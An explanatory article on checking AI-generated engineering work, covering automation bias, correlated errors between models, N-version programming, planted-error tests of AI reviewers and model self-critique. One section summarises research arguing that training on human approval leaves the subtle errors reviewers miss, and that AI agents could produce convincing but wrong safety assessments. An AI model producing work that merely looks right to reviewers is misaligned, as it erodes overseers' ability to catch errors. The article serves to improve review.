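The students in both studies knew they were meant to judge AI solutions, but in everyday work, people tend to accept a computer's output too readily or to stop looking for contrary evidence once they have that output. Psychologists call this automation bias. A reviewer with this bias may know enough to find the error and still not look for it.

Pradas Gómez and colleagues noticed something similar in themselves when a second agent had approved the jet engine agent's results. The Duke students, by contrast, were often too suspicious. One likely reason is that people taking a survey about AI errors expect to find some, whereas an engineer who has just approved 200 correct calculations expects the next one to be correct.

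Reviewers can reduce the effect by writing down a rough answer before they read the AI's. For the fan roof, this could be an estimate of the beam's natural frequency, which takes only a few minutes and gives the reviewer their own number to defend. Reading the AI's explanation first makes an independent estimate harder, since a clear explanation suggests which assumptions to make.

Planted errors could also help keep reviewers alert. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags to test screeners. An engineering company could insert a few known errors into documents for review, as long as it recorded them and removed them afterwards. It would also learn which kinds of error its reviewers miss.

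### Checking a model's work like a graduate's

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* advises engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior engineer who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. A checking engineer should review its work as they would a graduate's and should already be familiar with the calculation. The engineer who used the model remains responsible for the result.

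The guidance also recommends having the relevant design code at hand, because models can invent equations and clauses. It strongly discourages using a language model to approve a design without human review, on the grounds that models lack the experience, judgement and understanding of context to recognise subtle but serious errors.

Some of the guidance is outdated. It tells users not to let a model perform any calculations, and supports this with text that ChatGPT generated in June 2025. Newer systems often write code or call verified tools to do the arithmetic, as the jet engine agent did. They can still choose the wrong calculation, but reviewers can now spend less time on arithmetic and more on the inputs.

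The guidance also recommends asking for one step at a time, such as the formula for the bending strength of a beam, instead of the whole design. This makes each answer easier to check, but a necessary step can be missed if the engineer doesn't ask for it. If nobody asks about vibration, the answers about the fan roof's strength and sag can all be correct while its vibration goes unchecked. A reviewer should therefore list the checks the whole structure needs before looking at the ones the model did.

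The comparison with a graduate is useful for deciding who is responsible, but less useful for predicting where the errors are. Experienced engineers have worked with many graduates and know their typical mistakes. They also use the difficult parts of a calculation as evidence about the easy ones, since a graduate who handles buckling correctly will rarely use the wrong formula for the area of a circle.

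A reviewer can infer less from a language model's correct answers than from a person's. In Deutsch and Oca's tests, GPT-5.1 answered 11 of 20 basic mechanics questions correctly in all 100 attempts, but never got three others right. All the questions came from the same introductory test. The model received them as screenshots, so misread diagrams may explain some of the failures. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who saw several correct answers would have had little reason to expect the model to fail those three questions every time.

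### Whether AI errors are harder to spot

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will find errors in AI-generated research harder to detect than errors in human research. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems act as people intend. It warns that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that a new AI system is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

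One of their reasons is that AI systems make "alien" mistakes, which do not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might put the purpose of a secret test into the name of a file that the tested model can read. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Most of the engineering errors in the tests so far were ones that people make too, such as missing capacitors, swapped wires, outdated dimensions and wrong supports. Where they occur is more unusual. For example, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol correctly identified the group of trees that appeared on two sheets but still counted it twice. A reviewer who knew that a person had understood the overlap would probably not recheck the total. In engineering, the alien-mistake argument is therefore mainly a reason not to treat one correct part of a document as evidence that another part is correct.

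The other main reason Bowkis and colleagues give is optimisation pressure. Developers train models partly on human approval, which rewards work that looks right to the people judging it. If the judges can't recognise an error, training does not discourage it, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss.

An example with invented numbers shows what this would mean for a reviewer. A model's designs contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. Training removes 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. The reviewer catches 95% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones:

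| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 82 | 18 |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 13 | 13 |

The reviewer's detection rate falls from 82% to 50%, yet fewer errors get through. The better models' results on schematics and simulations are consistent with both effects. The total number of missed errors can still rise if people rely on the improved model for more work. With twice as many designs, the reviewer would miss 26 errors instead of 18. Bowkis and colleagues also expect reviewers to feel pressure to check large volumes of work quickly, which would lower the detection rate further.

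Optimisation pressure should be weaker where a test can judge the work instead of a person. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Calculating the number of bars in a slab is crisp, and developers can train a model on the correct answers. Deciding which loads a roof will face, or whether a hazard analysis is complete, is much fuzzier. The argument carries over well to these fuzzier tasks, because a plausible list of loads or hazards can win approval even if it omits the worst case.

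Tests can create a similar pressure. Training a model on a simulator doesn't discourage errors that the simulator can't detect, such as a wrong load case, so the remaining errors would be concentrated in the inputs and assumptions. This suggests that reviewers should spend most of their time on whatever the automatic checks don't test. However, nobody seems to have compared how well engineers detect AI and human errors of the same size.

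Engineering differs from alignment research most in the chance to correct mistakes later. Bowkis and colleagues write that in most fields, further experiments or the real system's behaviour eventually expose errors, but that a wrong assessment of a powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe first. Engineering includes both situations. Waterline's tests showed that the cloth was unsuitable before the company had built anything beyond pilot scale, and a faulty circuit board often fails on the bench. But a hazard analysis may omit a danger that arises once in several decades, and the plant can run normally for years without revealing the omission.

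## Second versions and second models: when checkers make the same mistake

Engineers can also look for errors without knowing where they are likely to be. Two people or two models do the same work separately, and if their answers differ, at least one is wrong. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed a form of this for software, called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program to the same specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's answer. Each extra version cost about as much as the first, so the method stayed mostly in safety-critical systems. Language models have now made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

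Comparing versions cannot reveal an error they all share, so its value depends on how often people or models working separately make mistakes on the same cases.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately by people fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. The researchers compared its output with the output of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

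The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests. If failures at these rates were independent, two or more programs should have failed together in about 127 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

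About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

Programs with the same fault did not always fail together, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result when the numbers are rounded. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it caused two or more of them to fail on the same test only eight times.

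Extra versions still helped a lot. A vote among three of the programs failed in about 40 of the million tests on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once.

### The critics' objections

The experiment angered some supporters of N-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, around 1990.

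Avizienis blamed a casual programming process and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that the UCLA programs with published failure rates had failed more often than theirs. One of their own participants had more than ten years of professional experience, but that participant's program tended to fail on the same inputs as the program of a student with no professional experience.

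The critics also considered 200 tests too few. Knight and Leveson explained that these were only an entry requirement, applied after the students had done their own testing. More testing might not have helped much. In a study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. A plausible reason is that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

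Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu reported a different result from their own experiment, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted. But they counted identical faults, not coincident failures, and Knight and Leveson point out that faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later measured coincident failures among 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

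Mark Joseph, another former student, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors. Whether the errors are similar matters more for checking than for voting. If two engineers calculate different wrong loads for a beam, they can still tell from the disagreement that something is wrong. When the two programs that control the Airbus A310's flaps disagree by too much, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. In this experiment, however, the distinction made no difference. Each program produced 241 yes-or-no results, and Knight and Leveson got the same outcome when they repeated the vote separately for each result.

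The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that the method is useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more. The uncertainty is greatest where safety requirements are strictest. Critical aircraft systems are allowed to fail at most about once in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at that level of reliability.

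### Why separate work fails on the same cases

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains mathematically why programmers make the same mistakes. Some cases are harder than others, and that is enough to produce shared mistakes even when programmers don't copy from each other or share a textbook.

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on case $x$. If two people write their versions separately, both versions fail on that case with probability $q(x)^2$. The probability that both fail on a random case is the average of this over all cases, $E[q^2]$. The variance of $q$, which measures how much the difficulty differs between cases, is by definition $E[q^2] - (E[q])^2$, so

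$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[q^2] = (E[q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

Assuming independence gives only the first term, $(E[q])^2$. Since a variance can't be negative, the true probability is at least that high, and the two are equal only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose two versions each fail with probability 0.01 on the same 90% of cases and 0.5 on the other 10%. Each version's average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. If their failures were independent, both would fail together with probability 0.059² = 0.0035. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, about seven times as much. When one version is wrong, the other is also wrong 43% of the time, compared with 6% if failures were independent.

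The gap grows with more versions. This table shows on how many of 10,000 cases every version fails:

| Versions | If failures were independent | With easy and hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | 590 |
| 2 | 35 | 251 |
| 3 | 2 | 125 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 31 |

The formula assumes that the same cases are hard for both versions. If one version comes from method A and the other from method B, the variance becomes a covariance:

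$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[q_A]\,E[q_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(q_A, q_B)$$

A covariance can be negative. If the two methods have the same failure rates as before but each struggles with a different 10% of cases, both fail on about 11 cases in 10,000, fewer than the 35 expected if their failures were independent. The hand calculation for the Sleipner platform worked this way because errors in the mesh could not affect it.

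More versions and different methods don't help if they all start from the same wrong information. If the specification leaves out the snow load, every version that follows it will too, so $q(x)$ is 1 for that case.

### What language models get wrong together

Developers train language models on much of the same text, so different models could easily find the same cases hard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

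Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often just because both are usually right. In a simplified form, it is

$$\frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For example, two models that each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly should agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 96%, the measure is (0.96 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.78, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. The models then share 80% of their errors. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

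These results are a warning for systems in which one model reviews another's work, such as the agent the US Department of Energy plans to use on nuclear licence documents. But both studies used older models, and multiple-choice questions differ from design reviews. A model that looks for errors in a finished document may also notice a mistake it would have made when writing.

More recent evidence comes from reviews of scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. When the researchers paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3%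 for two human reviewers.

This overlap limits the benefit of adding more models. One AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, but they would have raised 61% (1 − 0.73³) if each had found points independently of the others.

The overlap doesn't prove that the models share blind spots. Each AI reviewer could list at most five criticisms, so all three may have chosen the paper's most important problems. The AI reviewers also made some points that no human reviewer did, and the scientists considered 82% of these correct. Adding one model to a human reviewer therefore seems more useful than adding a third model to two others.

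### Planted errors and pooled reviews

Planting errors in documents, as AEC-Bench does with construction documents, makes it possible to count the errors that every reviewer missed. Reviews of real papers don't allow this because nobody knows every error in them. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose language models and two commercial review tools. The best single system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 errors, and the worst found 30. The general-purpose models together found 91, and all the systems together found 93.

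Pooling different systems was very effective, while running the same model three times found nothing new. The most useful addition to GPT-5.5 was Refine.ink, a commercial tool that found only 57 errors on its own but caught many that GPT-5.5 had missed. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with $0.30 for GPT-5.5. A team choosing a second reviewer should compare which errors each candidate catches that the first reviewer missed, not just its overall score.

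The seven errors that all 11 systems missed show that their misses were far from independent. If the errors had been equally hard and the systems had missed them independently, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been the product of their miss rates, which ranged from 0.29 for the best system to 0.70 for the worst. That product is about 0.00015, so between them the systems would almost certainly have found all 100 errors.

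Litvak had created all seven by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant, along with the information about registering the study in advance. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers reported only the results that suited them. The remaining text contained nothing false, so a reviewer had to know what should have been there to notice the omission.

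Engineering reviewers face the same difficulty with a forgotten load or a missing hazard. A list of the loads that apply to every roof would help more than another model that reads the same calculation. But the test doesn't show how common such failures are. The systems found nearly all of Litvak's original errors, so he made the set harder, partly by deleting text. He also checked only some of the planted errors by hand.

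Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter more when a team pools reviews. The 11 systems made more than 3,600 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, and nobody knows how many were right. Suppose each of three reviewers finds 60% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items, all independently. (These numbers are invented.) A team can investigate every flag, or only those that at least two reviewers raise:

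| Rule | Errors found | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any of three | 94% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 2.8% |

Investigating every flag finds many more errors but takes much more work. Requiring two reviewers to agree removes most false alarms, but it also discards errors that only one reviewer noticed, and catching those was the main benefit of pooling. If the reviewers' mistakes are correlated, the team gains less from either rule than the table suggests.

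### Reviewers with different tools

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and tested 12 review systems on both the altered papers and clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on the clean copies were clearly false. Comments on mathematics were false much more often. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine learning papers.

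Language models judged most of these comments and often disagreed about which ones were false. They agreed much more closely on whether a review had found a planted error. A human checker reached the same verdict on that question in 127 of 132 cases, though all the cases came from one paper. Unlike the judges in Goel and colleagues' study, the models did not favour reviews written by models from their own developer. One likely reason is that these models had a description of each error to compare with the review.

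The most encouraging result for second checks came from comparing two systems with different tools. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, retrieves the papers that an article cites and runs programmed checks on the article's numbers and equations. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, received detailed instructions and wrote its own scripts. Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, and Claude Code found 91%. Their detections had a correlation of only about 0.04, so they missed the same errors about as often as expected by chance.

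If the two systems' misses on numerical errors were independent in general, both would miss only about 2% of such errors (0.20 × 0.09). But there were only 45 numerical errors, of which Skepthical missed nine and Claude Code missed four, so one more shared miss would have changed the correlation noticeably. Across all types of error, the correlation between their misses was 0.27, so some errors were hard for both systems.

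Giving a reviewer different tools also doesn't guarantee that it will use them. Claude Code could retrieve cited papers but never did, and it found only 27% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which was required to retrieve them, found 47%.

### Several errors in one document

Each altered copy in Zubeldia and colleagues' test contained four errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a more general kind. Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A blatant error might distract a reviewer from a subtle one nearby, so the researchers checked whether detection of an error depended on how severe the worst of the other three was. The detection rate was 47% when the worst of the others was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant.

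These differences are too small to show an effect, but they don't rule one out. The uncertainty range for a blatant neighbour compared with a clear one runs from a drop of 12 percentage points to a rise of 1. The test also could not show whether the mere presence of other errors matters, because every altered copy had four errors. Testing that would require copies with a single error each, which means 12 altered copies of each paper instead of three, and the researchers could not afford that.

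More importantly for engineering, the researchers did not choose the four errors for their joint effect. A wrong citation and a wrong sign in an equation are separate problems, whereas the charger's doubled current and disabled temperature sensor together overheat the battery. The test measured distraction, so it does not show whether reviewers would recognise that two errors, each tolerable alone, are dangerous together.

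Errors in a paper's reasoning are somewhat closer to this, since a reviewer often has to compare a claim in one section with results in another. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes a reviewer that logs a paper's claims and updates their status as it reads. It found 27% of the logical errors planted in a set of papers, compared with 21% for the best of the other systems tested. The main version uses a small model, so larger ones may do better.

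Neither these tests nor AEC-Bench planted errors that are harmless alone but dangerous together. To build such a test from the battery charger example, researchers would prepare four versions of the schematic: a correct one, two with one error each, and one with both errors. They would calculate the cell's temperature in each version, under stated conditions, to confirm that only the version with both errors is hazardous. Each reviewer would see one version, without knowing which.

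The reviewers would also have to rate how serious each problem is. Correcting either error removes the immediate danger, so a reviewer has two chances to prevent it. One who notices each error half the time, independently, misses both only a quarter of the time. But a reviewer might notice both, call each one minor and recommend leaving them for the next revision. That reviewer would still get full marks if the test counted only the errors found.

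Researchers could use the versions with one error to identify reviewers who call everything dangerous, and the correct version to measure ordinary false alarms. They could then give the same schematics to pairs of reviewers, such as two copies of one model, two different models, or a model and an engineer, and count how often both miss the combined danger.

One charger design would not be enough, because distinguishing reliably between detection rates of 50% and 70% would take about 90 designs in each group. Experts would take a long time to write that many, but a program could change two values at a time in correct designs and keep the pairs of changes that break a safety limit only in combination. An engineer would still have to check that each change looks like a mistake somebody might make. The engineer would also have to create omissions by hand, because the program could only change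 values already in the design.

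## Asking a model to check its own work

The cheapest review of an AI-generated design is to ask the model that produced it to look for errors. Such a self-critique can take three forms, which differ in the information the model has:

- In an unaided critique, the model rereads its work in the same conversation and learns nothing new.
- In a fresh-session critique, the same model sees the finished work in a new conversation, without the steps that led to it.
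- In a critique with outside results, the model also sees the result of a calculation, test or simulation.

The feedback in EngDesign came from a simulator outside the model, while pcbGPT's validation agent mostly compared a circuit with summaries that the same model had written. Researchers have called both kinds of checking "self-correction", so findings about one can seem to contradict findings about the other.

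### Unaided critique in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested unaided critique on school mathematics problems and common-sense questions. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
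|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also got worse on both sets with all three review prompts the researchers tried. The models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was right. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer in mathematics, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

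Earlier studies reported gains from self-checking because they used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5 scored 84.3% in mathematics under that rule, since revision stopped once an answer was right. An engineer checking a new design doesn't have known answers to use in this way.

### The same error from a user and from the model

A model that misses an error may not know enough to recognise it, or may know enough and still not object. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains a statement such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1. In the other, the statement is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is

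$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering. These models often had the knowledge to correct the error but did not use it.

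Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, because common collections of example answers almost never show a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Reasoning models learn from text with many such corrections, and their blind spot was small or negative.

These figures come from errors that Tsui inserted into the models' replies. The benefit was much smaller for errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented those errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

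Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, placed a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning, then repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the model's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In ten combinations, the share of replies that openly rejected the error rose by 23 to 93 percentage points under the most effective label. In the other two, it rose by about 17 points, too little to rule out chance. The two reasoning models gained less than most of the others.

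Even without a new label, the models often worked out the right final answer without mentioning the wrong step. The omission does little harm in a homework problem, but in an engineering document the wrong value stays on the page, where somebody may copy it into the next calculation. Relabelling is also hard to use, because Chen and colleagues had to know which statement was wrong before they could repeat it.

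### Thirteen newer models

Newer models gain more from a review, though they still change some right answers to wrong ones. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen GPT, Grok and Gemini models to choose the best of four designs for a computer system, such as four rules for sharing work among machines. The models could read a simulator's predictions and its code, but the researchers had changed one calculation in the code. The change made the simulator recommend a worse design in half of the 58 problems, while in the other half the simulator still recommended the best one.

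The researchers then asked each model to review its choice and name any limitation of the simulator that mattered. Each model made 174 choices. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Wrong at first | Corrected in review | Newly wrong | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 14 | 1 | 24 |
| Grok 4.7 | 72 | 23 | 9 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85 | 31 | 10 | 64 |
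| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85 | 17 | 15 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 | 1 | 88 |

Together, the thirteen models corrected 179 of 955 wrong choices and changed 50 of 1,307 right ones to wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model to end with more wrong choices than it started with.

The models received no new evidence for this review, but the request directed their attention to the simulator, and they could open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at the altered code in 4% of conversations by its first answer and in 80% by the end of the review. Some of its improvement therefore probably came from reading more, and a user could have got the same gain by asking the model to read more at the start.

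### When a critique pays

A critique can remove errors and create new ones, so whether it pays depends on how many errors there were to begin with. Suppose a share $e$ of the items in a design is wrong. The critique detects a share $d$ of the wrong items and successfully repairs a share $c$ of those it detects, which leaves $e(1 - dc)$ wrong. It also raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of the correct items, and a share $h$ of these needless repairs does damage. The new error rate is

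$$e(1 - dc) + (1 - e)fh$$

With the invented values $d$ = 0.5, $c$ = 0.8, $f$ = 0.05 and $h$ = 0.5, the critique reduces a 10% error rate to 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.025 = 8.3%. The same critique raises a 3% error rate to 0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.025 = 4.2%, because a better design starts with fewer errors to fix and more correct items to spoil.

The critique breaks even when the errors it removes equal the errors it adds:

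$$e = \frac{fh}{dc + fh}$$

With these numbers, the break-even error rate is 0.025/0.425, or 5.9%. To do more good than harm at an error rate of 3%, the critique would need a false alarm rate below about 2.5%, half its current rate. Having the model propose repairs instead of making them also helps. If an engineer rejects nine in ten of the harmful repairs and accepts all the good ones, the break-even rate falls to 0.6%, though the review takes the engineer's time.

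*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses an equivalent formula with measured rates, in which recovery corresponds to $dc$ and harm to $fh$. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35%) and spoiled 159 of its 2,921 right ones (5.4%). At these rates, revision reduces errors only if the initial error rate is above about 13.5%. The model's was 10.7%, and revision raised it to 11.8%. Revising every answer reduced accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. More forceful instructions to change the answer increased harm more than recovery.

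By the same calculation, GPT-6 Astra's review in the simulator test would do more good than harm at any error rate above about 1%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's would do so only above about 46%. Astra's figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single correct choice that the review made wrong. The rates may also be quite different for circuits or drawings. A team could measure its own rates by planting errors in some old designs, leaving others correct, and counting how many flawed designs the review fixes and how many correct ones it spoils.

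A test of self-checking should measure both false alarms and failed repairs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often misclassify correct code as failing its requirements. A model can also acknowledge an error without fixing it. In one part of *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from earlier mistakes, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs but corrected it in none of them.

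### Critique in a fresh session

Tsui's results suggest an easy remedy, which is to show the model its work as if somebody else had produced it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them under four conditions:

| Review | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error |
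|---|---|---|
| Same session, one review | 28% | 26% |
| Same session, second review | 23% | 21% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 22% | 27% |
| Fresh session, finished work only | 27% | 32% |

Song first reported that review in a fresh session given only the finished work was better than every alternative. A later version excluded a run whose records could not be verified and compared the averages of the remaining runs. The fresh session was still clearly better than reviewing twice in the same session, but not significantly better than reviewing once. This may be because recent models, like the reasoning models in Tsui's test, have only a small blind spot for a fresh session to remove.

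Repeating the review can be worse than doing it once. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a second round increased false positives by 62%.

The model missed most of the errors in all four conditions. A program matched its reports to the planted errors by position and wording, so some correct reports may have been rejected, but the differences between error types are still informative. In the fresh session with only the finished work, the model found 48% of the factual errors, 19% of the omissions, and 13% of the errors that made the work unsuitable for its intended surroundings. An unmet assumption at an interface most resembles this last group, because the part can be sound in itself but unsuitable for where it will be used.

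### Checking claims during reasoning

*Grading the Graders* (2026) reports that agents that run their code and see the results consistently outperform generation without such feedback. These checks usually come after the model has finished, when it may have built many steps on an early mistake. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) check the steps while the model is still writing.

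One program scans a model's text for completed equations and passes them to a computer algebra system, which substitutes numbers for the symbols and compares the two sides. If they differ, the program deletes anything the model wrote after the faulty step. It then adds a short note that the line is wrong, usually with the two conflicting values but never the correct result, and the model continues from there. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and doesn't use a second model.

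On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, the checks raised the accuracy of three open-weight models from 62.4% to 68.0%, from 45.2% to 48.2% and from 23.4% to 24.8%. They made the answers only 6% to 7% longer. Nearly all the improvement came from answers where the program had flagged a step. Depending on the model, the program found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and the model then reached the right answer in 21% to 51% of those cases. The note begins with "Wait", which also reduced the blind spot Tsui described, so the word itself may account for part of the gain.

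The program checks each equation without reading the problem, which causes two kinds of mistake. It can reject a claim that is true under the problem's assumptions. Suppose a pipe has an outer diameter $D$ and an inner diameter $b$, and the model writes

$$\sqrt{(D - b)^2} = D - b$$

This is correct for every pipe, because the outer diameter is always larger. But if the program tries $D$ = 1 and $b$ = 3, the left side is 2 and the right side is −2, so the program makes the model redo a correct step.

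The program can also accept a correct calculation that starts from a wrong premise. For the floor beam with the wrong supports, it would accept the bending moment for fixed ends, because the arithmetic is right.

Running a model's own tests produces new results, but the tests have a similar weakness because the model chose what results to expect. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines finite-element programs that failed an independent benchmark. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the model's reference calculations shared an unvalidated assumption or an error. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both its program and its expected test results. The program passed Kimi K3's tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) also warns that tests written by language models tend to reflect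 the models' own patterns of error.

### Why errors that combine are a hard case

A critique usually follows the structure of the work. If a model reviews the faulty battery charger block by block, it repeats the checks on individual parts, which both wrong settings can pass. Reviewing each block again gives the same result.

A model is also likely to reuse a wrong assumption when it reviews its own design. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 values in a design are wrong, six because of wrong assumptions and four because of slips such as a misplaced digit. The critique detects 70% of the slips but only 10% of the wrong assumptions, and its other rates are the same as before. On average, it leaves 1.8 slips and 5.5 wrong assumptions and adds about two new errors. The total falls only from 10 to 9.5, and most of the remaining errors are wrong assumptions, which the model is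 unlikely to find in another review.

A model can also notice an error but misjudge its effect. In Hwang and colleagues' test, about a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the simulator's fault still chose the wrong design. Some kept a recommendation that the fault had made invalid, and others abandoned one that was still right. Each problem had only one fault, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that future work combine several, since their effects could compound or cancel out.

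The break-even formula doesn't account for errors that cancel, because it treats every successful repair as an improvement. For example, a critique might correct the thermometer that reads five degrees high but miss that its alarm limit is also five degrees too high. The alarm would then sound too late, even though the repair was valid. A model therefore has to recalculate the behaviour of the whole system after each repair.

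### Prompts for finding combined errors

Hwang and colleagues tested two additions to their requests. The first was an instruction to read the simulator's code and check it against the system's description before choosing a design. With this instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the fault in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. It chose correctly more often when the recommendation was wrong (59 of 87, up from 34), but less often when the recommendation was right (60 of 87, down from 76). The instruction may have made the model less likely to rely on the simulator in general.

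The other addition was a pair of questions in the review about whether a limitation affected all the designs equally and whether there was evidence that it overturned the leading design's advantage. With these questions, the models solved both the version of a problem with a valid recommendation and the version with an invalid one in 74 of 120 attempts, compared with 61 under the ordinary review. This is a small test in one field, but it supports asking about an error's consequences as well as whether the error exists.

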